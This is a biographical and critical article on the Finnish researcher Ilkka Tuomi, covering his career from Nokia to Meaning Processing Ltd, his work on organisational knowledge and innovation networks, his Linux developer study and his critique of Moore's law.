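# Ilkka Tuomi: career and main works, from Nokia Research Center to Meaning Processing Ltd

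## Education and career, from Nokia to an independent research company

Ilkka Tuomi (born 1958) is a Finnish researcher who writes about knowledge, innovation and digital technology. He worked at Nokia Research Center, the telecommunications company's laboratory, from 1987 to 2001, then at a European Commission institute in Seville. Since 2005 he has led his own research company in Helsinki, Meaning Processing Ltd. His books *Corporate Knowledge* (1999) and *Networks of Innovation* (2002) deal with how organisations learn and how innovations spread. In 2002 he also published an article against Moore's law, the claim that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote a reply. More recently Tuomi has written reports for the Commission on artificial intelligence (AI) in education, and has advised UNESCO and the Council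 of Europe on the same subject.

Much of the public record of Tuomi's career consists of short biographical notes that publishers, foundations and conference hosts print, probably from text he supplied. The notes agree on the outline but give few of the details that a full curriculum vitae would, and they contradict one another in a few places.

### Physics, AI and a doctorate

Ilkka Tuomi is a theoretical physicist with a "PhD in Philosophy" from the University of Helsinki, according to *Ilkka Tuomi*, an expert profile from the Spanish charitable foundation "la Caixa". The profile lists his specialism as knowledge management, the study and practice of how organisations create, keep and use what their members know. Finnish universities award the title *filosofian tohtori*, literally "doctor of philosophy", in the sciences as well as the humanities, and a foreign host could easily mistake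 it for a doctorate in the subject of philosophy. His specialism also suggests that the doctorate was in another subject, since knowledge management belongs more naturally to research on organisations than to a philosophy department. Neither the profile nor the notes from his other hosts give a thesis title, year or faculty.

His hosts also describe his profession differently. The same foundation introduced him in an interview as a philosopher and computer scientist, while STIAS, the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study in South Africa, lists his field as computer and information sciences. These labels are compatible with a degree in physics if one follows his account of how he moved between subjects.

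Tuomi described how his interests developed in *Ilkka Tuomi* (2025), an interview with the "la Caixa" Foundation in August 2025, when he was in Zaragoza to speak at a summer school on AI. "I've never been a specialist," he said. As a student of theoretical physics, he was drawn to living systems and to complex systems, whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parts. That interest led him to neural networks, computing systems loosely modelled on the connections between nerve cells, and to AI more widely. He turned to philosophy because anyone who talks about human intelligence soon has to ask what knowledge, perception, memory and thought are.

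Tuomi singled out Henri Bergson, the French philosopher who wrote on time, memory and evolution around 1900. He values Bergson for starting with living beings that act in their surroundings, rather than with a mind that forms a picture of reality, and for treating intelligence as a solution to practical problems. Tuomi called this a turning point in European philosophy, which until then had taken thought to be the contemplation of abstract concepts, and he sees the biological view of intelligence returning in present AI research. His account is very compressed as history, since the American pragmatists were tying thought to action in the same decades, but it helps show how Tuomi, a physicist interested in living systems, could come to treat knowledge as something people do.

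### Nokia Research Center, 1987 to 2001

Tuomi joined Nokia Research Center, Nokia's corporate research laboratory, in 1987. The laboratory was separate from the business units that designed and sold products. Nokia was then a conglomerate that made cables, tyres, rubber boots and televisions as well as telephones. By the time Tuomi left in 2001, the company was the world's largest maker of mobile phones.

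Tuomi's last post at Nokia Research Center was Principal Scientist, Information Society and Knowledge Management, according to Inforte's *Tuomi, Ilkka*, a note on the website of a seminar programme at the University of Jyväskylä. "Information society" was the usual policy term in the 1990s for an economy and society organised around digital networks. The job title suggests that Nokia by then employed him at least as much to work on questions about organisations and society as on engineering. He seems to have held the post for only part of his time at Nokia, although the "la Caixa" profile describes him as a principal scientist there for more than a decade. The author note for *Networks of Innovation* on the site of Abbey's, an Australian bookseller, says he worked at the laboratory "in various positions" from 1987 to 2001, most recently as principal scientist, and Inforte's wording agrees.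 Neither note dates the promotion.

What he did at Nokia before that is much less clear. An author note in UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* (2025), an anthology to which he contributed an essay, describes him as "one of the pioneers of AI in Finland" but does not connect the phrase with any system, publication or employer. Early AI work at Nokia is plausible because in the late 1980s many large companies were trying out expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and research on neural networks was reviving after a lean period. Tuomi's own recollections confirm that his interest went back to his student years, but they do not include a project at Nokia. Teuvo Kohonen, an older and internationally known Finnish researcher in neural networks, published his self-organising map, a method for sorting data without labelled examples, in the early 1980s. Since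 "one of the pioneers" comes from a contributor's note, it is safest to read it as meaning that Tuomi was early to the field.

According to Inforte, Tuomi had also taken part in European and international research projects since the 1980s and was the author of two international patents. The note does not give the patents' subject or dates, so they cannot be used to determine whether his technical work at Nokia concerned AI.

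### Berkeley and the Finnish technology agency

Near the end of his time at Nokia, Tuomi was a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked with the Spanish sociologist Manuel Castells. Castells's trilogy *The Information Age* had just made the "network society" a standard idea in social science. Castells argued that networks running on digital technology were replacing older hierarchies as the basic form of organisation in business, politics and culture. According to Inforte, Tuomi researched "the new dynamics of innovation networks".

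The note at Abbey's dates the visit from June 1999 to December 2000, while the Inforte note gives 1999 to 2001. The Abbey's dates are probably better because they are more exact and come from the older note, which describes Tuomi as "currently" a visiting scientist in Seville, a post he had left by the time of the Inforte note. Both notes extend his employment at Nokia to 2001, so on either dating the visit was a period away from the laboratory rather than a new job after it. Neither note mentions who paid for it.

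*Networks of Innovation* came out in 2002, soon after the visit. In a comment for the book, which Abbey's reproduces, Castells called it "an essential contribution" to understanding the information technology revolution as a cultural, social and organisational process. Castells had worked with Tuomi on the same theme, so his praise is evidence of their working relationship more than of the book's reception.

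According to Inforte, Tuomi also developed research strategy for two Finnish bodies before he moved to Seville. One was Tekes, the Finnish technology agency, which then distributed most of the state's money for industrial research and development. The other was the Finland Berkeley Information Technology and Society Program, whose name suggests a continued link with California. Inforte places both tasks before 2002 but gives no other dates. After working for one company at Nokia, Tuomi was helping public funders decide what research a country should pay for.

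### Seville, from 2002

In 2002 Tuomi joined the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies (IPTS) as a Visiting Scientist. The institute was the Seville branch of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. It studied how new technologies might affect the economy and society, and wrote up the results for the Commission departments that draft policy.

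This kind of work is called science for policy. In *On the Futures of Technology in Education* (2023), by Tuomi, Cachia and Villar-Onrubia, one of the JRC reports he wrote long after leaving Seville, the JRC gives its aim as "evidence-based scientific support to the European policymaking process". A disclaimer on the same page says that the contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. A JRC researcher therefore writes for policymakers but does not speak for them, and the Commission can use all, part or none of a report.

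The record does not show exactly when he left the JRC in Seville. Inforte lists that post directly before his work at Meaning Processing, which suggests he left in or around 2005. The "la Caixa" profile describes him as a "member" of the JRC, while the Abbey's and Inforte notes use the narrower title of Visiting Scientist.

Tuomi was later the sole author of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning, Teaching, and Education*, a JRC report edited by three other people. The report gives a contact address in the JRC's building in Seville, where the institute used to be.

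### Meaning Processing Ltd, since 2005

Tuomi founded Meaning Processing Ltd in 2005 and works there as Chief Scientist. UNESCO's author note describes it as an independent research institute in Helsinki, and the "la Caixa" profile calls it an "independent research initiative" that promotes ethical and human-centred approaches to technology. Its Finnish name is Oy Meaning Processing Ltd, where *Oy* means limited company. It is therefore a private company rather than a university department or a public body.

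None of his hosts gives the number of its staff, and Tuomi is the only person they connect with it. Its work is easier to trace, because the notes list several assignments from what seem to be its early years. Inforte mentions that Tuomi led the socio-economic part of BREAD, a project on "Broadband for All" within the Sixth Framework Programme, the European Union's main research fund for 2002 to 2006. BREAD was a coordination action, a type of grant that pays for bringing researchers and their results together and not for new experiments. A slightly later note, WISE's *Ilkka Tuomi*, from the World Innovation Summit for Education in Qatar, adds three more tasks:

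- a handbook of foresight in universities, foresight being organised thinking about possible futures, used to inform decisions and not only to predict;
- scenarios of the "next-paradigm information society" for the Finnish technology agency, which had by then become the Finnish Funding Agency for Technology and Innovation;
- a draft of the vision statement for the Information Society Technologies Advisory Group, a high-level body that advised the Commission on where its research on computing and communications should go.

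The clients that can be identified from this list are public bodies, most often the Commission. Since public bodies commissioned or funded much of the work, "independent" must mean that no university, ministry or larger firm owns or directs the company, rather than that it keeps its distance from government.

Tuomi also advised the European Commission. WISE records that he sat on its Socio-Economic Expert Group on Information Society and served as an expert in several of its working groups, on subjects including Internet security, digital identity, open-source software, scientific computing infrastructure, regional innovation and future mobile technologies. He also reviewed European Union projects on learning with technology worth more than 33 million euros in total. Over his career he worked in the Commission's science service, did research with its funding, reviewed other people's projects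 for it and advised it on what to fund next, so he had first-hand experience of the system he was writing about. Such overlapping roles are common in European research policy, where few people specialise in any one subject.

He was on the executive board of the Finnish Information Society Forum and was twice a nominated member of the scientific council of Sitra, the Finnish Innovation Fund, a public foundation that answers to parliament and funds work on the country's future. WISE does not date these appointments. It also lists him on the editorial boards of the *European Journal of Education* and of *First Monday*, a peer-reviewed online journal about the Internet. *First Monday* had published several of his articles, including his 2002 article on Moore's law.

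It is harder to judge how far this advice changed policy. Inforte and WISE both state that Tuomi's texts served as background material for national, regional and European research strategies, for the World Summit on the Information Society (a United Nations conference in 2003 and 2005) and for the revision of eEurope, the European Union's programme for getting its citizens and businesses online. The two notes share much of their wording, so they probably derive from one text, and neither links particular writings to particular decisions. It is plausible, given the posts he held, that officials had his work in front of them, but showing that it changed their decisions would require the policy documents themselves.

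In the first half of 2016 Tuomi held a residential fellowship at STIAS. The institute's older profile page, *Ilkka Tuomi*, connects him with a project on complexity and the question of whether it unfolds in degrees. This topic was close to the subject that had first drawn him away from physics. STIAS lists two of his later publications as related to its projects, both about how people think about the future. "Ontological Expansion" is a chapter in the *Handbook of Anticipation* (2018), and "Chronotopes of foresight" is a 2019 journal article on the models of time and space behind different kinds of futures research.

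## Two books on how organisations learn and how innovations spread

Biographical notes credit Tuomi with five books, but library records firmly identify only two. Metaxis published *Corporate Knowledge: Theory and Practice of Intelligent Organizations* in 1999, and Oxford University Press published *Networks of Innovation* in 2002. CSAuthors, an online computer science bibliography, lists 14 of his papers from 1995 to 2024 and no books. The other three books could be Finnish titles that such catalogues miss, or long reports that someone counted as books.

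Tuomi's two known books are about how a group comes to know something that none of its members knew before. *Corporate Knowledge* covers this inside companies, and *Networks of Innovation* covers it among people who often don't share an employer.

### Organisational memory and Vygotsky

*Corporate Knowledge* grew out of conference papers that Tuomi wrote at Nokia. In *Abstraction and history*, Tuomi (1995) distinguished between storing an organisation's experience as agreed abstractions, such as a design rule, and storing it as episodes, such as the story of the failed project that led to the rule. He argued that an organisation needs both in order to learn, and that each requires a different kind of computer system. The paper drew on experience of supporting design work, from strategic planning to the specification of product concepts, which suggests the kind of work he did at Nokia in those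 years. A 1996 paper treated organisational memory as a matter of communication, and its subtitle mentions power and ambiguity.

In the last of these papers he turned to Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist who held that thought develops through social interaction and through tools such as language. Vygotsky described how children learn to form concepts, starting with a small child who sorts objects into heaps based only on chance visual impressions. Later the child forms what Vygotsky called complexes, grouping things by real but shifting connections, for example by matching a trapezoid to a triangle and then a square to the trapezoid. At the next stage, that of pseudoconcepts, the child uses a word correctly because adults do, but does not yet have the idea behind it. To form a true concept, the child must single out abstract features and recombine them.

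Vygotsky's evidence included an experiment by his colleague Lev Sakharov with 22 wooden blocks. Each block had one of four nonsense words on its underside. *Lag* meant tall and large, *bik* flat and large, *mur* tall and small, and *cev* flat and small. The child saw the word on one block and tried to pick out the others with the same word. The successive wrong guesses showed how the child was thinking.

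In *Vygotsky in a TeamRoom*, Tuomi (1998) repeated this with adults at work, a team developing a knowledge management framework in a large multinational company. They shared documents in TeamRoom, a program in which a team normally agrees on its filing categories beforehand. The experimenter added *lag*, *bik*, *mur* and *cev* as categories without explaining them, filed about one document a day under them, and asked members to send in a private definition once a word seemed clear.

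People started using the words long before they could have known what they meant. *Bik* appeared on the third day with a single document in it, and a member filed something there on the fifth. On the ninth day, another member used *mur* correctly three hours after it appeared. On the fourteenth day, someone filed a document under *bik* that belonged under *mur*. A second person made the same mistake within two hours, and a third did so the next day. One member complained that the categories should have meaningful names and put a document into all four.

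Tuomi compared the early successes to a child's pseudoconcepts, since the team could use a word before anyone had defined it. He also saw that the members were mostly guessing how the experimenter thought, which was easier because the experimenter belonged to the team. The experiment involved one team over about three weeks, with no comparison group, and he called the observations preliminary. Members may have repeated the *bik* error because they copied one another, or just because the two categories were easy to confuse.

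Tuomi still concluded that a team has to be small, because its members must keep renegotiating what their words mean. In real work there is no hidden right answer, and the meaning of a category drifts as people add documents to it, until the first and last have nothing in common. He thought that in practice this renegotiation also required people to meet in person.

### The model in *Corporate Knowledge*

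In the book, Tuomi develops this view of learning into a general account, which he called the 5-A model after its five processes: anticipation, appropriation, articulation, accumulation and action.

- Anticipation: a technician expects a new part to cure a fault, and it doesn't. The failed expectation shows that her picture of the equipment is wrong somewhere.
- Appropriation: she learns what others already know, from colleagues and manuals, and makes it her own.
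- Articulation: she puts the problem into words and relates it to other problems, perhaps by naming a new type of fault.
- Accumulation: the name and the remedy pass into the team's memory, in its records but also in its habits and tools.
- Action: the team repairs equipment with the new idea in mind, which tests it and sets up new expectations.

The processes need not run in that order. Three of them bring in new knowledge, through surprise, through other people and through language. Accumulation retains that knowledge, and action connects all of this to practice.

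Tuomi had to improve on the model of Ikujiro Nonaka, the Japanese management scholar whose work dominated the field. Nonaka described knowledge creation as a cycle between tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily state, and explicit knowledge, which they can write down. People share tacit knowledge by working together, put it into words, combine it with other explicit knowledge, and absorb the result through practice. Gourlay, in a critique of Nonaka, reports other scholars' complaints that the model overlooks learning theory and does not explain how new ideas arise. Tuomi's use of Vygotsky directly answers the first complaint, but he only partly answers the second. A failed expectation explains why someone starts looking for a new idea, but not why they find one idea rather than another.

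In their master's thesis, the Finnish students Karjalainen and Leinonen (2003) credited Tuomi's 1999 work with adding the importance of social interaction to earlier views of knowledge management. RealKM's *The 7C’s knowledge management (KM) models (part 2)* (2025) cites a 2023 review in which John Edwards and Antti Lönnqvist found that the field still relied too heavily on models from its earliest days, including Nonaka's.

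### Why data come last

Another of those persistent models is the hierarchy of data, information and knowledge, often with wisdom on top. Data are usually described as simple facts that become information when someone combines them into a meaningful structure. Information becomes knowledge when someone puts it in context and can use it to make predictions. In *Data Is More Than Knowledge*, Tuomi (1999; dated 2000 in some catalogues) reversed this order, arguing that information exists only where there is already knowledge, and data only where there is already information. In his view, there are no raw facts to collect, because someone must first decide what counts as a fact.

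A telephone company that wants a customer database must first decide what a customer is. If a father pays for three phones that his children use, the company could count one customer, three or four, depending on its knowledge of its business and what it wants to do. The database designers then turn that knowledge into a structure with fields for the name, starting date and status, where a status of "L" means that nobody has made a call for 90 days. This structure is information, in the sense of meaning given a definite form. Only then can a clerk enter data, such as an "L" in the status field.

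The order matters for anyone who builds such systems. A new employee who finds the "L" must know the company's rule to read it, and more data will not supply what the designers left out, such as why the caller stopped. If the company later sells prepaid cards to anonymous buyers, its idea of a customer no longer fits and the database cannot record them. Tuomi concluded that a system for organisational memory based on the usual order would differ from one based on his, and that the difference could affect how easily an organisation changes.

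One objection is that the argument depends on definitions. DAMA Finland, an association of data management professionals, complains that published definitions of the three terms contradict one another, even on whether the terms refer to something inside people or something people make. The complaint is about the hierarchy in general, but it also counts against a reversed hierarchy, because if "data" means whatever reaches the senses, data come before knowledge again.

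Tuomi is right if his claim is narrowed to designed records. Whatever the words mean, somebody has to choose the distinctions before anyone can fill in a record. This also holds for sensors and automatic logs, since an engineer chose what they measure. But Tuomi has not shown that learning runs only one way. The telephone company may notice that its lapsed customers come back every summer, and then the data have changed the knowledge that shaped them. The traditional pyramid has fared worse. According to an article in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), the model would now generally be considered unsatisfactory.

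### *Networks of Innovation*

The titles of Tuomi's papers show that he moved from studying companies to studying networks around 1999. That year he also wrote *Inside innovation clusters*, on collective knowledge creation in networks and communities. *Internet, Innovation, and Open Source* (2001) described how the group behind Linux, a free operating system, had grown into what he called an ecology of communities. The article gives his affiliation as Sitra, the innovation fund, which lists *Networks of Innovation* as number 249 among its own publications. Sitra probably supported the research, at least part of which dates from his stay in Berkeley.

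The central claim of *Networks of Innovation* (Tuomi, 2002) is that a new device or program becomes an innovation only when some community changes its practices. According to Tuomi, people adopt a new thing when they can fit it meaningfully into their existing practices, and what they make of it often surprises its developers. The publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Mighty Ape, summarises this as the view that innovation "is about creating meaning".

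In Tuomi's view, users do part of the inventing. One device can also become several innovations, because different communities put it to different uses. In the more familiar picture, an inventor has an idea, a firm turns it into a product, and the product spreads unchanged, with users deciding only whether and when to buy it.

The early Internet is his most elaborate case. Packet switching, which cuts messages into small pieces that travel separately, came from at least two places. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation in California wanted a communications network that could survive an attack, while Donald Davies at the National Physical Laboratory in Britain wanted many people to be able to use computers interactively. The American defence research agency then paid for a network, the ARPANET, largely so that researchers could share expensive machines. Its users took to email, although no one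 had planned the network for that purpose. Email joined programs for leaving messages on a single computer to the new means of moving files between computers.

Email is an example of what Tuomi called combinatorial innovation. According to the publisher's description at Agenda Bookshop, he argued that innovation develops either when a community becomes increasingly specialised or when people recombine resources that different communities have already produced. He thought that better communication networks had made recombination more important. The World Wide Web is a good example of recombination. When Tim Berners-Lee proposed it at CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a way to keep track of information there, linked documents were already an old idea and the Internet was in place to carry them.

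Linux seems the best case for a lone inventor, since Linus Torvalds wrote the first version himself in 1991, as a student in Helsinki. But that version was small, with 88 files that had a median length of 37 lines. It followed three earlier generations of Unix-type systems and appeared just as cheap personal computers and the Internet allowed enthusiasts to work together. As Tuomi later put it, "Linux emerged exactly when it became possible." He thought that popular history adjusts such facts afterwards to make Torvalds and Berners-Lee the inventors.

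Some of these ideas had precedents. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had long before separated invention from innovation, and Eric von Hippel had been documenting inventions by users since the 1970s. Tuomi added an account of how a community gives a technology its meaning, combining psychology in Vygotsky's tradition with research on communities of practice, groups who learn a craft by doing it together.

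Prominent people in the field praised the book on its cover. John Seely Brown, a former director of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, admired its account of Linux for "sidestepping the ideology of open source", and Abbey's also reproduces endorsements from Nonaka and the management professor Georg von Krogh. Like Castells's comment, these endorsements give little indication of how critical readers received the book.

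An academic reviewer was more divided, praising the case histories and the emphasis on social life but finding the account of traditional innovation theory too narrow. Tuomi seemed to say both that the theory had always been wrong and that it had worked tolerably well before the Internet. The reviewer also found his model of open collaboration too optimistic, because small contributions can do harm as well as good, people who come and go as they please rarely form a lasting community, and a group without formal authority may end up with a tyrant.

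Tuomi's own evidence supports the reviewer on this last point. He wrote in the book that the social structure of Linux resembled a medieval village, which suggests it was unequal, and the data he published two years later support the same conclusion.

### Counting Linux developers

Since March 1994, each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, has included a text file called Credits. Contributors enter their own names, email and postal addresses, and a line or two on what they did, and the release managers accept only those they regard as real contributors. In *Evolution of the Linux Credits file* (2004), Tuomi used 21 versions of the file to trace how the developers had spread across the world.

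This was harder than it looks, because people had written the entries for other people to read. A simple program that took the last address line as the country would record "Oxfordshire, UK." for one developer and "No fixed address" for another. Where an entry lacked a country, Tuomi looked for it in email addresses, later versions of the file, Internet registries and interviews. In the last version he needed these sources for 77 of the 418 people, and six remained unplaced. The file is a fair illustration of his argument about data, because a reader who knew the community could understand it at once but a program could not.

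The number of names grew from 80 in March 1994 to 418 in July 2002. The largest national groups in 2002, with Finland for comparison, were as follows.

| Country | March 1994 | July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36 | 154 |
| Germany | 15 | 69 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 32 |
| Canada | 2 | 23 |
| Australia | 3 | 20 |
| Netherlands | 8 | 18 |
| Finland | 5 | 9 |

Only seven countries had more than ten developers, and India and mainland China had none. All but two of the 418 people were men, though Tuomi assumed this for six whose sex he could not confirm.

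He acknowledged the limits of the figures. The file is cumulative, so someone who stopped work years ago counts the same as someone active. Torvalds's move to California shifted one developer from Finland's count to that of the United States. Some people in the file had done little, while the people who wrote the compiler on which Linux depends were not listed.

Kernel developers were harsher. David Weinehall (2001), in *Re: Past CREDITS files*, told a student who wanted to study the file that it was "pretty useless", because many very important contributors were missing. Another reply, quoted in *Fw: Re: Past CREDITS files*, warned that the stock-market flotation of the Linux company Red Hat had prompted a rush of new and updated entries. Tuomi's numbers are consistent with this warning. The flotation was in August 1999, and in the development versions the file grew by about three names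 a month in the year to June 1999, more than six a month from then until March 2000, and between three and four a month for the rest of 2000.

David Lancashire claimed in 2001 that the United States had few kernel developers for its population because American programmers could earn so much elsewhere. Tuomi answered that Lancashire had used only one version of the file, that American numbers showed no obvious slowdown during the Internet boom, and that the European Union had about 20 per cent fewer developers per head than the United States. The comparison with Europe is a good answer, but the point about the boom is weaker because some of the apparent growth may have come from earlier contributors who only then added their names.

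In a 2004 report, the Alexis de Tocqueville Institution, a Washington think tank, used a draft of the study and took gaps in the file as a sign that Linux might contain other people's code. Tuomi thought this was plainly wrong and replied that the file was a "hall of fame" with no legal bearing on who wrote what. Early versions of Linux had no such file because the few people involved knew each other's work. Tuomi added in a note that the report was probably written mainly to promote Microsoft's interests. He based this partly on a conversation with its lead author and on what he knew of the institution's funding.

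Tuomi was also wary of drawing general laws from Linux. The project was exceptionally successful, and its developers had built tools that later projects could start with. Nobody in 2004 could announce 88 files of a rudimentary operating system to a newsgroup and expect the response Linux had received, because Linux had helped to change the conditions that made it possible.

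## Criticism of Moore's law and of technology forecasting

Tuomi is probably best known for *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, an article that *First Monday* published in November 2002, the same year *Networks of Innovation* came out. He reviewed four decades of evidence on computer chips and concluded that Moore's law "never was valid." Tuomi thought that chips had never followed the law and that other writers, who were then debating when physics would end it, were therefore asking the wrong question.

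### How the law changed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote an article about the cost of making chips. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so adding more made each component cheaper. But chips with more components were more often defective, and past some point the cost of the discarded chips outweighed the saving. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970. He also found that the number of components on actual chips had doubled roughly every year since 1959, when it was a single transistor. At that rate, sixteen doublings from 1959 would give about 65,000 components by 1975.

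In 1975 Moore, by then running Intel, slowed the forecast to a doubling about every two years. He also quietly switched from the cheapest chip to the most complex one. By 1979 he was calling his curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted that year had between a tenth and a thousandth of the components it allowed. In the 1980s other people began to quote a doubling time of 18 months, and in the 1990s they applied it to processor power, then to whole computers and the price of computing.

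| Version | What doubles | How often | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 12 months | About 1,000-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chip | 24 months | 32-fold |
| Popular version | Computing power, often at a fixed price | 18 months | About 100-fold |

Moore denied being the source of the popular 18-month doubling time ("I never said 18 months"). He traced it to an Intel colleague who had combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds (the number of cycles a processor runs each second). Tuomi doubted this explanation because people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds rose slowly. He found the figure on Intel's website, in the work of several economists and in the chip industry's official roadmap, although the roadmap's editors based their near-term processor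 forecasts on a doubling time of three years. A *Physics Today* article printed a graph showing a doubling time of about 26 months with a caption that implied 18.

### Moore's check of 1975

In 1975 Moore also reviewed his first forecast and found that it had held up well. He explained the growth since 1959 as the product of several factors. The largest chips had become about 20 times bigger, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Tuomi calculated the second figure as 25 from Moore's line widths. Moore's two figures multiply to 640, but he was explaining a chip with about 64,000 components. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as better layouts and better isolation between components.

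Tuomi called this a "logical hat-trick". The chip was a memory device that stored 16,384 bits, and Moore had plotted it at roughly 32,000 components before treating it as if it had 64,000. Tuomi may have been too hard on Moore. Robert Schaller, whose 1996 history of the law Tuomi cites, wrote that the device did contain almost 65,000 components, consistent with four per bit. Tuomi's objection about cost is stronger, because the 1965 forecast concerned the chip with the lowest cost per component, and Intel stopped making this one within months.

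Moore's breakdown helps to explain his new rate. He believed that engineers had nearly exhausted the scope for cleverness, so further growth could come only from bigger chips and finer lines. Those two factors had together contributed a 640-fold increase over 16 years, or a doubling about every 21 months, which is close to the two years he then forecast.

### Transistors, speed and prices

Before testing the later versions of Moore's law, Tuomi had to decide which year to assign to each chip. The 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but its shipping volume might place it in 1983. Anyone free to choose between such dates can make irregular growth look steady.

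Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Under the popular version of Moore's law, in which the number doubles every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had nearly 1.5 billion, so that version is badly wrong about transistor counts. Doubling every two years gives a much closer figure of about 52 million, roughly a quarter too high after 29 years. Tuomi reported this result but gave it little emphasis.

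Tuomi put more weight on how uneven the growth had been. Across all Intel's processors, the transistor count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and every 54 months in the early Pentium families. It then rose quickly, mostly because Intel had started to put memory on the same chip as the processor. This took one Celeron processor from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a couple of months in 1998. However, Tuomi's data included the cheap and late variants of each processor, while Moore's 1975 forecast was about the most complex chips. The count doubled about every 20 months between the first 80386 (275,000 transistors in 1985) and the first 80486 (1.2 million in 1989).

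Speed is harder to measure. Intel's ratings in millions of instructions per second rose about tenfold in the first ten years, doubling about every three years, and then did not rise for about three and a half years from 1982. The ratings also became less informative because processors came to differ in how much work one instruction did. Standard test programs were meant to solve this, but manufacturers learned to write software that did well on the tests. Tuomi concluded that nobody had a well-defined measure that could show computing power had grown exponentially.

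Claims about price must account for changes in quality. The median desktop computer cost about as much in 1999 as in 1978 but was far better. Economists therefore estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as more memory or a faster processor, and use this to calculate how the price of a computer of the same quality has changed. In most studies available around 1990, the estimated fall was 20 to 30 per cent a year. For desktop computers over a longer period, Tuomi relied on estimates by Ernst Berndt and two colleagues.

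| Period | Yearly fall in price | Time to halve, according to Tuomi | Time to halve, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

The last column corrects an apparent slip. Tuomi's figures are how long something growing by 18, 34 or 41 per cent a year would take to double, but a price falling by the same percentage halves sooner. By his method, a price that fell by 50 per cent a year would take about 21 months to halve, instead of 12. The slip matters most for the late 1990s. Tuomi concluded that prices had not halved every 18 months even then, but on these estimates they halved in slightly less time than that.

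Tuomi also cited the economist Ariel Pakes, who estimated that quality-adjusted computer prices fell by only about 17 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, a rate that halves prices in about 45 months. Tuomi's claim that nobody knew how to measure these prices was better supported, because the estimates differed so widely.

### An industry that found new demand

Tuomi still had to explain why the chip industry had advanced so fast if no law was driving it. He noticed that Moore's reasoning in 1965 had left out the buyers. "In this economy, demand is infinite," Tuomi wrote, since customers must be ready to buy whatever the factories produce if manufacturing cost alone decides how chips develop.

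Real demand ran out several times. In the mid-1960s customers wanted hundreds of specialised chips in batches of 10 to 100, and designing them all was ruinously expensive. Memory chips and microprocessors avoided this problem because one design could serve many buyers, whose own programmers did the remaining work. In Tuomi's phrase, the industry "solved its biggest problem by making it someone else's problem". In 1984 and 1985 customers bought about a third of what they had said they would need. Prices collapsed, and Intel shut about a dozen factories and stopped making the main type of memory chip rather than spend $400 million on a new generation.

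Each time, new uses came from outside: calculators, then larger computers, the IBM PC, and the Web. New software also used up the extra speed and gave people a reason to replace their machines. Chip makers often priced chips below their current cost and counted on costs to fall, as Robert Noyce had first done at Fairchild in the early 1960s. Tuomi thought this had drawn more money into technology than a better balance of supply and demand would have.

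This account describes the industry's past well and fits Tuomi's view that users do part of the inventing, but it did badly as a forecast. He expected demand to start holding the industry back, now that computing made up more than a couple of per cent of national economies, and he thought free software such as Linux would break the link between new programs and new chips. Instead, phones, data centres and AI brought new demand, much of it for machines that run Linux. Clock speeds did level off within about three years, but the cause was heat, the kind of physical limit that Tuomi thought other writers overemphasized.

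### The exchange with Kurzweil

Forecasts that use Moore's law to date future events depend heavily on the rate of doubling. Kling, in *The Pessimist*, took Tuomi's data to mean a doubling time nearer three years, which would give tenfold growth in a decade instead of a hundredfold. The rate mattered especially to Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions of machine intelligence rested on the growth of computing. Emerson (2003), in *Technological Acceleration*, announced that Kurzweil would debate the matter at Stanford with the biologist Michael Denton and Tuomi, whom the notice called a "Techno-Philosopher".

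Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in "Exponential Growth an Illusion?". His theory did not depend on Moore's exact words. He held that the amount of computation a dollar buys had grown exponentially for about a century, through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law covered only integrated circuits, so mistakes about its history did not affect the longer trend. He also believed that the growth was itself speeding up.

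Tuomi replied with a "Response to Kurzweil". In his 2002 article, he had already given two reasons to resist a theory of this kind. First, computing power has no single measure because it depends on the task, and a trend over a century compares machines that did very different jobs. Second, exponential growth, as Tuomi defined it, depends only on the present state of what is growing, like money in an account at fixed interest. The chip industry's growth had instead depended on new uses that others found for its products.

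Tuomi was right about the wording of the law. Moore gave two rates for two different quantities, but neither rate was a doubling every 18 months, and neither concerned computer speed. A later article, *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017), treats the law as "a fluid idea" that changes form and therefore cannot end. The roboticist Rodney Brooks declared the law over after "a solid fifty year run", which makes sense if it means the regular shrinking of components on silicon.

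The evidence favours Kurzweil's view that computing grew exponentially. Tuomi's bank account comparison is too strict a test, since a population can grow exponentially for a century with the help of good harvests and new medicines. The yearly price falls he took from Berndt compound to a roughly 1,500-fold drop between 1976 and 1999. Transistor counts also kept rising long after he wrote. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 104 billion transistors on each of its two joined chips. Although a graphics processor is a different product from the Intel 4004, the number of transistors on one chip doubled about every 25 months in the more than half a century between them.

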